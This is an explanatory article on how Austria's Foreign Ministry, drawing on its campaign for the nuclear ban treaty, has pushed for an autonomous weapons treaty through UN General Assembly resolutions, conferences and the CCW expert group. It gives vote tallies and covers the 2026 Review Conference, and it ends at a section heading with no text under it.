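# Austria's Foreign Ministry and the nuclear ban treaty as a model for an autonomous weapons treaty

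## How the nuclear ban treaty was made, and where autonomous weapons are negotiated

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action after a person activates it. States have discussed whether to limit such weapons by treaty since 2014, but no treaty exists yet. Austria's Foreign Ministry is one of the more persistent advocates for one. It had earlier helped lead the campaign for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), or nuclear ban treaty, which 122 states adopted in 2017. No nuclear-armed state took part.

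Alexander Kmentt, the diplomat who directs the ministry's disarmament department, is a central figure in both efforts. He worked on the nuclear campaign from its early years and now argues publicly for rules on autonomous weapons. He has also written much of the inside history of the nuclear campaign. Because he took part in it, his account is more dependable on dates, numbers and Austria's own reasoning than on the motives of the states that opposed the campaign.

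### The weapons and the two-tier approach

States have not agreed on a legal definition of autonomous weapons, as Kmentt (2025) noted in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, but they are usually described by the same two functions, selecting a target and attacking it. Taken literally, these descriptions cover some old weapons, such as the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since about 1980. In automatic mode, it can detect an incoming missile, track it and open fire without a sailor picking the target. It causes little controversy because it fires at objects close to the ship and the crew can switch it off.

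The worry is about weapons such as a small drone that searches a town and attacks the people its software classifies as fighters. Whoever launched it would not know whom it would strike, or exactly where and when. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, makes the people who carry out an attack responsible for distinguishing civilians from combatants, weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and taking precautions. Kmentt argues that if the people in charge cannot understand or predict a system, they cannot keep the control the law requires, and it becomes hard to hold anyone accountable afterwards. Kmentt also raises objections that humanitarian law does not settle, including the indignity of letting a machine target a human being, bias in the data behind the software, and the likely use of such systems by police and border guards.

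The proposal with the most support is the two-tier approach. The first tier prohibits autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully under international humanitarian law. The second allows the rest under restrictions, such as limits on the area and duration of an attack and a requirement that operators understand what the system will do. A ship's defensive gun would presumably fall into the second tier, and a weapon with unpredictable effects into the first. The difficulty is where to draw the line. Some states speak of "meaningful human control" and others of "appropriate human judgement", and they disagree about how much prediction and understanding either phrase requires. According to Kmentt, a small group would prefer not to draw any lines.

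### Two forums, two sets of rules

Most of the talks have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They decide by consensus, so an objection from one participating state can stop a negotiation from starting or its result from being adopted.

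The UN General Assembly in New York decides by vote. Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to its First Committee, where every UN member has a seat, and then to the full Assembly. A majority can convene a conference to negotiate a treaty over the objections of other states, but the resolution does not oblige those states to attend, and the treaty binds only the states that join it. Choosing a forum therefore partly means deciding whether to let the major military powers block a text in the hope that they will accept it, or to negotiate one without needing their consent, knowing they may stay out of it.

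Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, put autonomous weapons on the diplomatic agenda with a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. CCW members held informal meetings on the weapons from 2014. In 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group), which is open to all CCW members and has met since 2017. In 2019 the members agreed on 11 guiding principles, which affirmed that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, but created no new obligations.

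In 2023 the members extended the expert group's mandate to 2026 and asked it to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The wording is a compromise, since an "instrument" can be a treaty or a political declaration, and a group that formulates elements is not yet negotiating either. Kmentt attributes much of the slow pace to the consensus rule, and reports that Russia used procedural tactics to delay discussion and rejected any expression of urgency in the group's reports. He also asserts that a few states promoted the CCW as the venue in 2016 because they knew they could block progress there, but the article offers no document to support this claim about their motives. In December 2023 the General Assembly also adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which Austria introduced.

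### The humanitarian initiative, 2010 to 2014

Supporters of nuclear disarmament had faced the same obstacle for longer. The Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body of 65 states whose task is to negotiate disarmament treaties, also decides everything by consensus, down to minor points of procedure. By 2015 it had negotiated nothing for almost twenty years. In an article for a 2015 issue of the journal of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), *The human cost of nuclear weapons*, Kmentt described how a group of states got around this obstacle.

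The opening for the nuclear ban treaty came from a phrase agreed in 2010 at a five-yearly review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). This 1968 treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and commits its members to pursue disarmament. The conference's final document, which all the members accepted, expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". The five nuclear-weapon states apparently took this for a routine concession. In 2012 sixteen states, including Austria, turned the phrase into a joint statement and began to collect signatures. The text barely changed from one meeting to the next, while the number of supporters grew roughly tenfold in three years.

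| Date | Meeting | Delivered by | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | NPT preparatory meeting | Switzerland | 16 |
| October 2012 | First Committee | Switzerland | 34 |
| April 2013 | NPT preparatory meeting | South Africa | 80 |
| October 2013 | First Committee | New Zealand | 125 |
| October 2014 | First Committee | New Zealand | 155 |
| April 2015 | NPT review conference | Austria | 159 |

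The sponsors wanted wide support for their statement, but they did not give up its central sentence to get it. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, asked them to delete the words "under any circumstances" from the declaration that nuclear weapons must never be used again. South Africa, which coordinated the group, replied that the phrase was not a legal claim. After an intense debate at home, Japan signed in October 2013 with the words still in. Australia then organised a milder statement for American allies. It warned that a ban would not eliminate nuclear weapons without the engagement of the states that have them. The Australian statement had the support of 17 states that year and 24 by 2015. Kmentt points out that the original statement had never mentioned a ban, and takes the Australian wording as a sign that the allies already feared one.

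Three conferences ran alongside the statements. Norway held the first in Oslo in March 2013, with delegates from 127 countries, and limited the discussion to evidence. The main finding was that no state or international body could give adequate help to the victims of even one nuclear detonation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had told its national societies in September 1945, within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, that nuclear weapons should be abolished, because its staff had seen hospitals destroyed there and almost nobody left to treat the wounded. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War supplied newer research on how a limited nuclear war would damage the climate and food production. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of civil society groups, brought hundreds of activists to its own forum before the Oslo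 meeting.

The five NPT nuclear-weapon states jointly boycotted the Oslo conference, arguing that it would divert attention from practical steps towards reductions. India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons outside the NPT, attended. According to Kmentt, the five assumed that a discussion without them would look futile, but the boycott backfired because many other governments found that they could finally have the discussion they wanted. Attendance rose afterwards, which fits this account, although the campaign was also recruiting hard by then.

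Mexico hosted the second conference in Nayarit in February 2014, with 146 states. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki testified, and researchers presented cases in which accident or error had nearly led to the use of nuclear weapons. The Mexican chair then went further than Norway had, declaring in a summary issued on Mexico's own responsibility that the time had come for a diplomatic process towards a legally binding instrument. The summary delighted ICAN, but American allies protested that it did not reflect their views.

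### Vienna and the Austrian Pledge

Austria had announced at the opening of the Nayarit conference that it would host the next one, so it inherited the dispute. Allied governments repeatedly asked Austria through diplomatic channels whether the conference was meant to start negotiations, and ICAN insisted that it should. Kmentt, then head of the ministry's disarmament department, was one of the organisers, and the 2015 article sets out the ministry's reasoning. Austria assured the allies that the conference would not launch a diplomatic process and that the chair's summary would reflect all views. It presented the conference as a contribution to the NPT, which made it awkward for the allies to stay away.

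Austrian officials also tried to persuade the United States to attend. They judged that Washington had begun to see the boycott as harmful, and that the Ukraine crisis had given it less reason for solidarity with Russia. The United States agreed to attend, and Britain followed. France and Russia stayed away, and China sent only a former diplomat who registered as an academic. When the conference met on 8 and 9 December 2014, 158 states took part, along with the Red Cross and several hundred representatives of civil society. The programme added testimony from people harmed by nuclear tests and a session on how existing law applied to the consequences of nuclear explosions. The chair concluded that no comprehensive legal norm universally prohibited nuclear weapons.

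As Austria had promised, the summary recorded both majority and minority positions, so it gave no political direction. Austria gave its own in a separate document, the Austrian Pledge, which it issued "solely in her national capacity, and without binding any other participant" (Austria, 2014). The government pledged to work with others to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons, and called on NPT members to "fill the legal gap" for prohibiting and eliminating them. Michael Linhart, the secretary-general of the Foreign Ministry, presented the pledge at the close of the conference, and few participants had expected Austria to go beyond the summary, according to a report by Rebecca Johnson, a disarmament campaigner.

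Austria's pledge was a simple device, and probably the most important one for the later comparison with autonomous weapons. A conference that includes opponents of a ban cannot agree to call for one, but its host can issue a national declaration without anyone's consent and then invite other governments to sign it. Austria promised in the pledge to take the findings to the NPT and the UN, but did not specify what kind of diplomatic or legal process should produce a prohibition, so a government could endorse the pledge without committing itself to a particular negotiation.

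Austria spent the following months collecting endorsements. It also submitted the pledge to the 2015 NPT review conference, where Foreign Minister Sebastian Kurz delivered a joint statement on behalf of 159 states. More than seventy governments had endorsed the pledge before the conference opened on 27 April, and 109 had by the time it ended on 22 May. By then the Austrian Pledge had been renamed the Humanitarian Pledge. The nuclear-weapon states argued that the humanitarian conferences had produced nothing new, and said they had built their deterrence policies in full knowledge of the consequences. But the review conference failed because the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the final text's passage on the Middle East. Kmentt observes that support for the pledge grew as the negotiations deteriorated. Endorsements eventually reached 127, according to ICAN's *Austria*, a profile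 of the country's nuclear policy.

### From the pledge to a treaty

The campaign moved to the General Assembly, where it could win votes. A 2015 resolution set up an open-ended working group on nuclear disarmament, which met in Geneva during 2016. According to ICAN, more than 100 states took part, and most favoured a prohibition. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the group too. In August the group's report recommended that negotiations begin in 2017. Australia objected and insisted on a vote. Its objection would have blocked the report under a consensus rule, but the report passed by 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions.

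Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa then put a draft resolution to the First Committee, although the nuclear powers had lobbied against it for weeks. The committee approved it on 27 October 2016 by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions (Reif, 2016, *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks*). The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. China abstained, according to Kazinform's *UN votes for nuclear weapons ban negotiations launch*. The full Assembly confirmed the mandate on 23 December by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions.

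The resolution also called for the negotiating conference to meet in New York under the General Assembly's rules of procedure, unless the participants chose other rules, according to the text the International Panel on Fissile Materials reproduced in *UN First Committee passes resolutions to advance nuclear disarmament and FMCT* (2016). The sponsors had thus secured voting on the treaty text as well as on the decision to negotiate, so no single participant could hold up the result.

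The conference met for one week in March 2017 and three weeks in June and July. Austria was one of its vice-presidents. On 7 July the participants adopted the treaty by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member at the talks, voted against, and Singapore abstained. The treaty prohibits its parties from developing, testing, producing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, from hosting those of other states, and from assisting anyone in these activities. Kurz signed it for Austria on 20 September 2017, the day it opened for signature. ICAN received the Nobel Peace Prize that year. Austria ratified the treaty on 8 May 2018, becoming the ninth state to join. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification. Kmentt presided over the first meeting of its parties, in Vienna in June 2022.

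Kmentt's book on the campaign, *The Treaty Prohibiting Nuclear Weapons*, came out in 2021 and draws on internal strategy documents in Kmentt's possession. Kmentt (2021), *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW*, gives the reasoning more briefly. Kmentt explains that supporters chose a prohibition because it was the only potentially transformative step they could take without the nuclear-armed states. On the day the treaty was adopted, the US State Department dismissed it as at best a distraction and at worst a source of deeper division. Kmentt replies that it could hardly distract from disarmament steps that nobody was taking, and that states which boycott a process are poorly placed to call it divisive. Another criticism is that the treaty will not eliminate a single weapon. Kmentt accepts that it cannot do so by itself while the nuclear-armed states remain outside it, but argues that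 it creates a legal basis for elimination and puts pressure on those states in the meantime.

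## What Austria has done on autonomous weapons since 2022

Austria's General Assembly diplomacy on autonomous weapons began with a joint statement, as the nuclear campaign had. In the First Committee in autumn 2022, 70 states supported the statement, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty.

### The first resolution and the Vienna conference

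A year later Austria submitted a draft resolution with ten partners: Belgium, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland (Kmentt 2026, *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*). The sponsors asked the Assembly only to stress the urgent need to address the concerns that autonomous weapons raise, and to request that the Secretary-General collect the views of member states.

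Even so, the First Committee held 11 separate votes on parts of the text before approving the whole text on 1 November 2023, by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, according to the UN record reproduced in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The United States neither opposed the text nor abstained. The full General Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/241 on 22 December. An online post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, gives the count as 152 votes in favour.

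Austria then held its own conference, "Humanity at the Crossroads", in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. More than a thousand people attended, including delegates from 144 states. Foreign ministers spoke on two panels with the president of the Red Cross and the UN's disarmament chief, and Pope Francis sent a message. Austria (2025) told the UN a year later that the conference aimed to raise awareness of the legal, ethical and security problems and build momentum for regulation. Alexander Schallenberg, then foreign minister, suggested that this might be the present generation's "Oppenheimer Moment", a reference to the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb.

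At the 2014 nuclear conference, Austria put its own demands in a national pledge, separate from the chair's summary. In 2024 it invited governments to associate themselves with the chair's summary itself, which covered the expert panels. Forty states had done so by May 2025, a little over a year after the conference, whereas the nuclear pledge had 109 endorsements within six months. The comparison is somewhat unfair because governments could also show their support by voting for the resolutions, but the summary does not seem to have rallied governments as the pledge did.

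Austria set out what it wanted from a treaty in its reply to the Secretary-General's request for views. It supports the two-tier approach, with a fairly broad first tier that would prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and weapons that select and attack human beings in a way that violates their dignity. A weapon could fall under the second prohibition even if it worked as its designers intended. For all other autonomous weapons, operators would have to understand how the system works and assess the setting in which they mean to use it. They would then have to limit the duration and area of the operation, the number of attacks or the types of target, as circumstances required. Austria would also drop the word "lethal" from the usual UN term, since humanitarian law protects civilians against injury as well as death.

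On 5 October 2023 the Secretary-General and the Red Cross president jointly urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026. Austria's submission also called this an appropriate target date and warned that any further delay would reduce the treaty's effect.

### The New York consultations and the later resolutions

The second resolution, 79/62, convened two days of open informal consultations in New York in 2025, where all UN members could discuss the Secretary-General's report. The Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry could also take part. Human Rights Watch (2024) welcomed the consultations as a new forum under UN auspices. But the resolution's sponsors had included a condition that the talks support the mandate of the expert group in Geneva.

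In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), Stop Killer Robots called it "extremely disappointing" that the sponsors had not used the resolution to launch negotiations. It blamed a few heavily armed states, which it did not name, for demanding changes that narrowed the text. This suggests that majority voting does not remove the pressure to compromise. Austria could have won a vote on a stronger text, but it was evidently also trying to keep the number of opponents low, and only three states voted against the resolution.

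Delegates from 96 states came to the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. The sessions covered legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions, several of which the expert group had barely discussed. Austria pointed to the risk that armed groups and criminals would acquire the weapons, and the risk that two opposing systems would react to each other too fast for anyone to stop an escalation. It also asked which human rights problems would remain if CCW members agreed on a two-tier instrument. Austria described the meeting as a "bridge" between the Assembly and the Geneva talks, and encouraged states outside the CCW to join it or attend its talks as observers.

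The draft of the third resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), encouraged states to hold "further exchanges" but did not provide for more consultations. Its main request was that CCW members work towards completing the expert group's set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The sponsors also softened a reference to the Secretary-General. In 2024 the Assembly had noted his repeated calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations on a treaty. In 2025 it noted calls to "commence" them, along with a remark that the CCW's work was moving in the right direction. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots again said that the text was modest and that most states wanted more.

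The table lists votes for, against and abstaining, in that order. The full Assembly figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the voting records for the UN General Assembly resolutions from those years, both titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | 164–5–8 (1 November 2023) | 152 in favour (22 December 2023) |
| 79/62 | 161–3–13 (5 November 2024) | 166–3–15 (2 December 2024) |
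| 80/57 | 156–5–8 (6 November 2025) | 164–6–7 (1 December 2025) |

In autumn 2026, 163 states voted for a fourth resolution in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The expert group had completed its work by then, and 128 countries had agreed on its text in Geneva in early September, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

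These majorities overstate the support for a treaty. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, counted 130 states that had ever expressed support for a legally binding instrument. Only 76 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. At least thirty governments must therefore have voted for the 2026 resolution without having declared support for a treaty. A government can easily vote for more discussion, particularly when the discussion takes place in a body where it can still block the result.

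### Who is in the coalition

All ten of Austria's partners from 2023 were still co-sponsors in 2025, when the group had grown to thirty countries besides Austria. Brazil, Ireland and Mexico had also joined Austria in sponsoring the 2016 resolution that opened the nuclear talks. Belgium is a more surprising co-sponsor because it belongs to NATO, and almost all NATO members stayed away from those talks. Norway and Croatia, also NATO members, co-sponsored the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons but were not listed as co-sponsors in 2025. Autonomous weapons therefore divide American allies in a way that the nuclear ban did not.

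Some of the sponsors also sought support in their own regions. Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone each hosted a regional conference, as did Luxembourg and Trinidad and Tobago, which were not in the core group. Two of these conferences produced joint positions before the Assembly first voted. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries endorsed the Belén Communiqué, which called for the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Fifteen Caribbean states adopted a separate declaration that September. Austria therefore did not have to win over every small delegation separately in New York.

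Stop Killer Robots plays roughly the role that ICAN played in the nuclear campaign. It lobbies governments, tallies their positions and publicly asks for more than Austria has been willing to put to a vote. But Austria and the campaign have disagreed little about the immediate route. For the second half of 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked governments to use the First Committee to declare their intention to start negotiations urgently, and then to support a mandate for a new CCW protocol at the convention's review conference in November.

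The Red Cross gives the coalition authority on humanitarian law, and Austria cites and shares its legal position that existing law applies to autonomous weapons but does not go far enough. The Red Cross president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General renewed their joint appeal on 25 August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). They called the expert group's text an ideal basis for negotiations.

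The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, organised a 2015 open letter in which AI researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. It later released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of small drones that hunt people.

### Austria's reasons for using the Assembly

In April 2026, Kmentt explained Austria's use of the Assembly to the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum for South-East Asian states and their partners. By then he was Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, where the expert group meets.

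Kmentt said the resolutions "democratize" the discussion because every UN member can join in, including states that are outside the CCW or cannot afford to follow its meetings. Few countries are developing autonomous weapons, but he expects the weapons to be cheap and to spread easily, so that countries with no say in Geneva will face the consequences. The argument suited the audience because, as he pointed out, CCW membership is low in that region.

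Kmentt also argued that the expert group's mandate was too narrow. It concentrates on humanitarian law and leaves out human rights law, international criminal law, the spread of the weapons and the danger of unintended escalation. Police forces may use autonomous weapons outside armed conflict, and escalation between states is a natural subject for the First Committee.

Finally, the resolutions put pressure on the expert group in Geneva by setting out what the wider membership expected of it and making clear that results were due. There is some evidence that this helped. The group completed a text in 2026, as the Assembly had asked, and Kmentt said the New York consultations had exposed its chair to a wider range of views. But the chair had been drafting that text since 2024 under the CCW's own mandate, so it is hard to tell how much the Assembly contributed. The pressure also did not lead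 to treaty negotiations. On 21 November 2026, CCW members agreed only to further talks on new rules within two years, and left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

The resolutions may also be meant to assemble a majority that could later negotiate outside the CCW, and they would certainly be useful for that. Kmentt did not give this as a reason, and said he hoped CCW members would take up the text themselves.

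### How far the nuclear precedent goes

| Step | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | 16 states in 2012, 159 by 2015 | 70 states in 2022 |
| Conferences | Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna, 2013–2014; 158 states in Vienna | Regional conferences, then Vienna in 2024 with 144 states |
| Text open to endorsement | Austrian (later Humanitarian) Pledge, 127 states | Chair's summary, 40 states by May 2025 |
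| Talks under the Assembly | Working group in 2016, which recommended negotiations | Two days of consultations in 2025, with no power to recommend |
| Mandate to negotiate | December 2016, by 113–35–13 | None |
| Treaty | July 2017, adopted by 122 states | None |

Austria's early steps on autonomous weapons closely match those of the nuclear campaign. The nuclear campaign then used the Assembly to take the decision away from a body that worked by consensus, which Austria has not tried with autonomous weapons. None of its resolutions on them has opened negotiations, and the sponsors have repeatedly sent the work back to the CCW. The nuclear campaigners had a mandate to negotiate four years after their first joint statement, but their resolution drew 38 votes against it in committee, far more than any text on autonomous weapons. Austria's resolutions since 2023 have won larger majorities at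 least partly because they ask for less.

Two differences from the nuclear case help explain the caution. The nuclear campaigners bypassed a deadlocked Conference on Disarmament, whereas the expert group on autonomous weapons had a draft that Austria liked. The weapons also differ. Kmentt stressed in April that autonomous weapons are not weapons of mass destruction and that many actors will be able to buy them. Most of the states that adopted the nuclear ban had no prospect of owning nuclear weapons, but many governments in the present coalition could buy autonomous weapons within a few years. They therefore have more to lose from strict rules, and perhaps more to gain from rules that also bind their neighbours.

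Austria did not present the nuclear ban as a model or precedent in its main statements on autonomous weapons, including its 2024 submission and Kmentt's 2026 remarks. The reference to Oppenheimer compares the technologies without mentioning the treaty. In New York in 2025, Austria pointed to the many disarmament treaties that apply humanitarian law to a particular weapon as a legal precedent, naming the CCW as an example. In a report on its humanitarian law activities, Austria (2026) described its work on autonomous weapons and on the nuclear ban in separate passages, without connecting them. The same report lists pledges on both subjects that Austria submitted to an international Red Cross conference and left open for others to join. The comparison therefore rests on a similar sequence of steps and the involvement of Kmentt and several of the same governments.

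### Support and disagreement at home

The policy has had cross-party support in Austria. On 17 April 2024, shortly before the Vienna conference, parliament adopted an all-party motion urging the government to keep working for a binding instrument. On 30 November 2026, nine days after the disappointing result in Geneva, the foreign affairs committee of the National Council, the lower house, unanimously passed another resolution. The three governing parties (the conservative ÖVP, the social democratic SPÖ and the liberal NEOS) had drafted it. They asked the foreign minister to keep pursuing a binding international ban on autonomous weapons that lack human control over target selection and the use of force, legal rules for all other autonomous weapons, and a common position among EU states.

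The parties disagreed, however, about what Austria should do by itself. The Greens wanted a national law against fully autonomous weapons that operate unpredictably and independently choose and attack human targets. Gudrun Kugler of the ÖVP said that the governing parties agreed with practically all the Greens' core demands but had concerns about Austria acting alone. David Stögmüller of the Greens replied that Austria could not credibly represent its position abroad without such a law, and attributed the resistance to a single department of the defence ministry. This exchange is from parliament's own account, *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (APA-OTS, 2026). In 2026 the defence ministry did introduce a stricter procedure for checking the legality of each new weapon before acquiring it, but the procedure does not prohibit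 any category of weapon.

Austria will also be able to raise the subject on the Security Council in 2027 and 2028. The General Assembly elected it on 3 June 2026 with 131 votes, ahead of Germany's 104, according to ABC News' *Portugal and Austria defeat Germany for seats on the UN Security Council* (2026). In the November committee meeting, a member of the far-right FPÖ proposed that Austria focus on a few themes there, including a ban on autonomous weapons. Foreign minister Beate Meinl-Reisinger answered that she already regarded it as a core theme of Austrian foreign policy. The Council could give the issue more prominence, but Austria would have even less chance of passing binding rules there over the objections of the United States, Russia and China than in the General Assembly, because each of them can veto the Council's resolutions.

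## Whether to negotiate inside or outside the CCW

Governments that want rules on autonomous weapons have to decide whether to negotiate them in the CCW, where the major military powers take part and any of them can block a decision. The United States and several of its allies want to keep the talks there. Austria has asked the CCW for a negotiating mandate while building support outside it, and some campaigners favor negotiating elsewhere. The expert group had to finish its text in September 2026, and the CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, had to decide in November what to do with it.

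### Why some states want to stay

Klare (2024) reports in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* that Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Türkiye, Britain and the United States indicated at the 2024 Vienna conference that the CCW was still the most appropriate forum. The usual argument for the CCW is that rules on weapons work only if every militarily significant state takes part. A government that limits its own weapons while a rival does not may put its soldiers at a disadvantage. Kmentt, who disagrees, reports that some Western states share the frustration with the CCW but fear that another process would exclude the major powers and produce rules that ignore military needs.

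The consensus rule has some practical value because a cautious government can join the talks early, knowing that the others cannot outvote it on national defence. The method also worked in 1995, when CCW members adopted a protocol banning blinding laser weapons. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have all since joined it. An autonomous weapons treaty that bound these five states would be worth more than one that bound none of them.

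The United States and Russia, however, have defended the CCW without wanting a treaty from it. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that both have said they prefer open-ended "discussions" to negotiations and voluntary "guidelines" to a protocol. The United States had already issued a political declaration on military AI in 2023. It holds that autonomous weapons have legitimate uses if they comply with international law and stay within a responsible human chain of command. A government that says "keep it in the CCW" may therefore want a strong protocol that everyone joins, or no binding rules at all, and it is often hard to tell which.

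### Kmentt's criticism and Austria's two tracks

Kmentt's 2025 article contains the fullest Austrian criticism of the CCW, although he wrote it in a personal capacity. He objects to the consensus rule and to the expert group's mandate, which he considers so narrow that even complete success would settle only the questions of humanitarian law.

Kmentt also answers the argument that everyone must take part. He doubts that weapons beyond human control offer much military advantage, and he points out that armed forces have had more than ten years to put their interests to the expert group. He argues that a government that refuses any rules until all its rivals accept them is in effect accepting weapons it believes to be unlawful, both for itself and for its rivals. He calls the insistence on universal agreement "disingenuous" because it lets governments look committed to diplomacy while blaming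 others for the standstill.

This argument is persuasive for the first tier, because a government gives up little by renouncing weapons it could not lawfully use. It is weaker for the second tier, where a limit on the area or duration of an attack might deny an army an option that its opponent keeps. Kmentt expects clear rules to help commanders, but such rules do not remove the disadvantage if only one side follows them.

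Despite his criticism, Kmentt did not propose leaving the CCW talks. He wanted the expert group to finish early, by the end of 2025, and recommend negotiations on a binding instrument, while supporters built political momentum elsewhere. He conceded that there was "not yet a sufficient partnership" for taking up the discussions in another forum.

Austria followed this course in October 2026. With Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, it formally proposed that the CCW negotiate a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons in 25 days of meetings during 2027. The group would submit a draft by the end of that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The seven governments specified no prohibitions and proposed to build on the expert group's text. Klare had counted Austria among the states at the Vienna conference that echoed calls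 to leave the CCW, but his evidence shows only that they supported negotiating a treaty, which could be a CCW protocol.

### The case for leaving

In Vienna in 2024, Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, called the CCW process "a dead end" because states such as Russia could block any meaningful measure. He said that the General Assembly should negotiate a new treaty. Human Rights Watch's 2022 report, *An Agenda for Action*, had recommended either a General Assembly process or an independent one run by willing states outside the UN, like those used for landmines and cluster munitions.

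On this view, having the major powers in the room is worth little if they attend to prevent a result. A process open to any state but controlled by none could set a clear standard first and seek wider membership later. Its supporters would not have to weaken the text for governments that might never ratify it.

By 2026 both organisations were nevertheless pressing the CCW to act. In September the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations to begin at the Review Conference, according to its *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026). Shortly before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act decisively there would leave civilians dangerously exposed. In practice, Austria and the advocates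 of leaving the CCW now differed little, since all were prepared to try it once more.

### The expert group's text

The expert group agreed on a text on 5 September 2026 that defines lethal autonomous weapons systems and lists elements for a possible instrument. The Netherlands, which chaired the talks, called the agreement a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026).

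Reaching consensus weakened the draft. American and Russian negotiators had removed a number of safeguards, including provisions on ethics and oversight, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). The article relays a *Washington Post* investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. One person who followed the talks described the result to the *Post* as "death by a thousand paper cuts".

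Supporters of a treaty decided to work with the text despite the deletions. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text did not reflect all the progress that states had made, but it was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Automated Decision Research recorded Brazil using nearly the same words a year earlier, on behalf of 42 countries, about an earlier draft. Supporters had a tactical reason to accept the text, since rejecting it would have left them nothing to negotiate from in November. Negotiators with a mandate could restore the deleted provisions, because a set of elements is only a starting point.

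### Russia's dispute over observers

The Review Conference nearly failed before anyone discussed weapons. Russia objected to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations speak during CCW meetings. Its real target was the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only in one segment at the end of the day, and only if they avoided politics. It also wanted a guarantee that the segment would stop if any member complained.

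In the week before the conference, Russia held up two smaller CCW meetings over this demand, and both ended without adopting an agenda, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). Ireland, speaking as holder of the EU Council presidency, said the conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers said. The United States and Britain also objected to them. In many other UN bodies, a majority could have settled the matter with a procedural vote, but CCW practice does not provide for one.

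Russia then blocked the agenda of the Review Conference itself on its opening day, 16 November, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The delegates got around this by meeting informally for the rest of the week, without the observers. In Global Issues' *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, pointed out that the conference therefore never carried out its task of reviewing the convention. He also said that many delegations regard the EU as disruptive and hypocritical because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine but says little about Gaza.

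### The proposals and the final night

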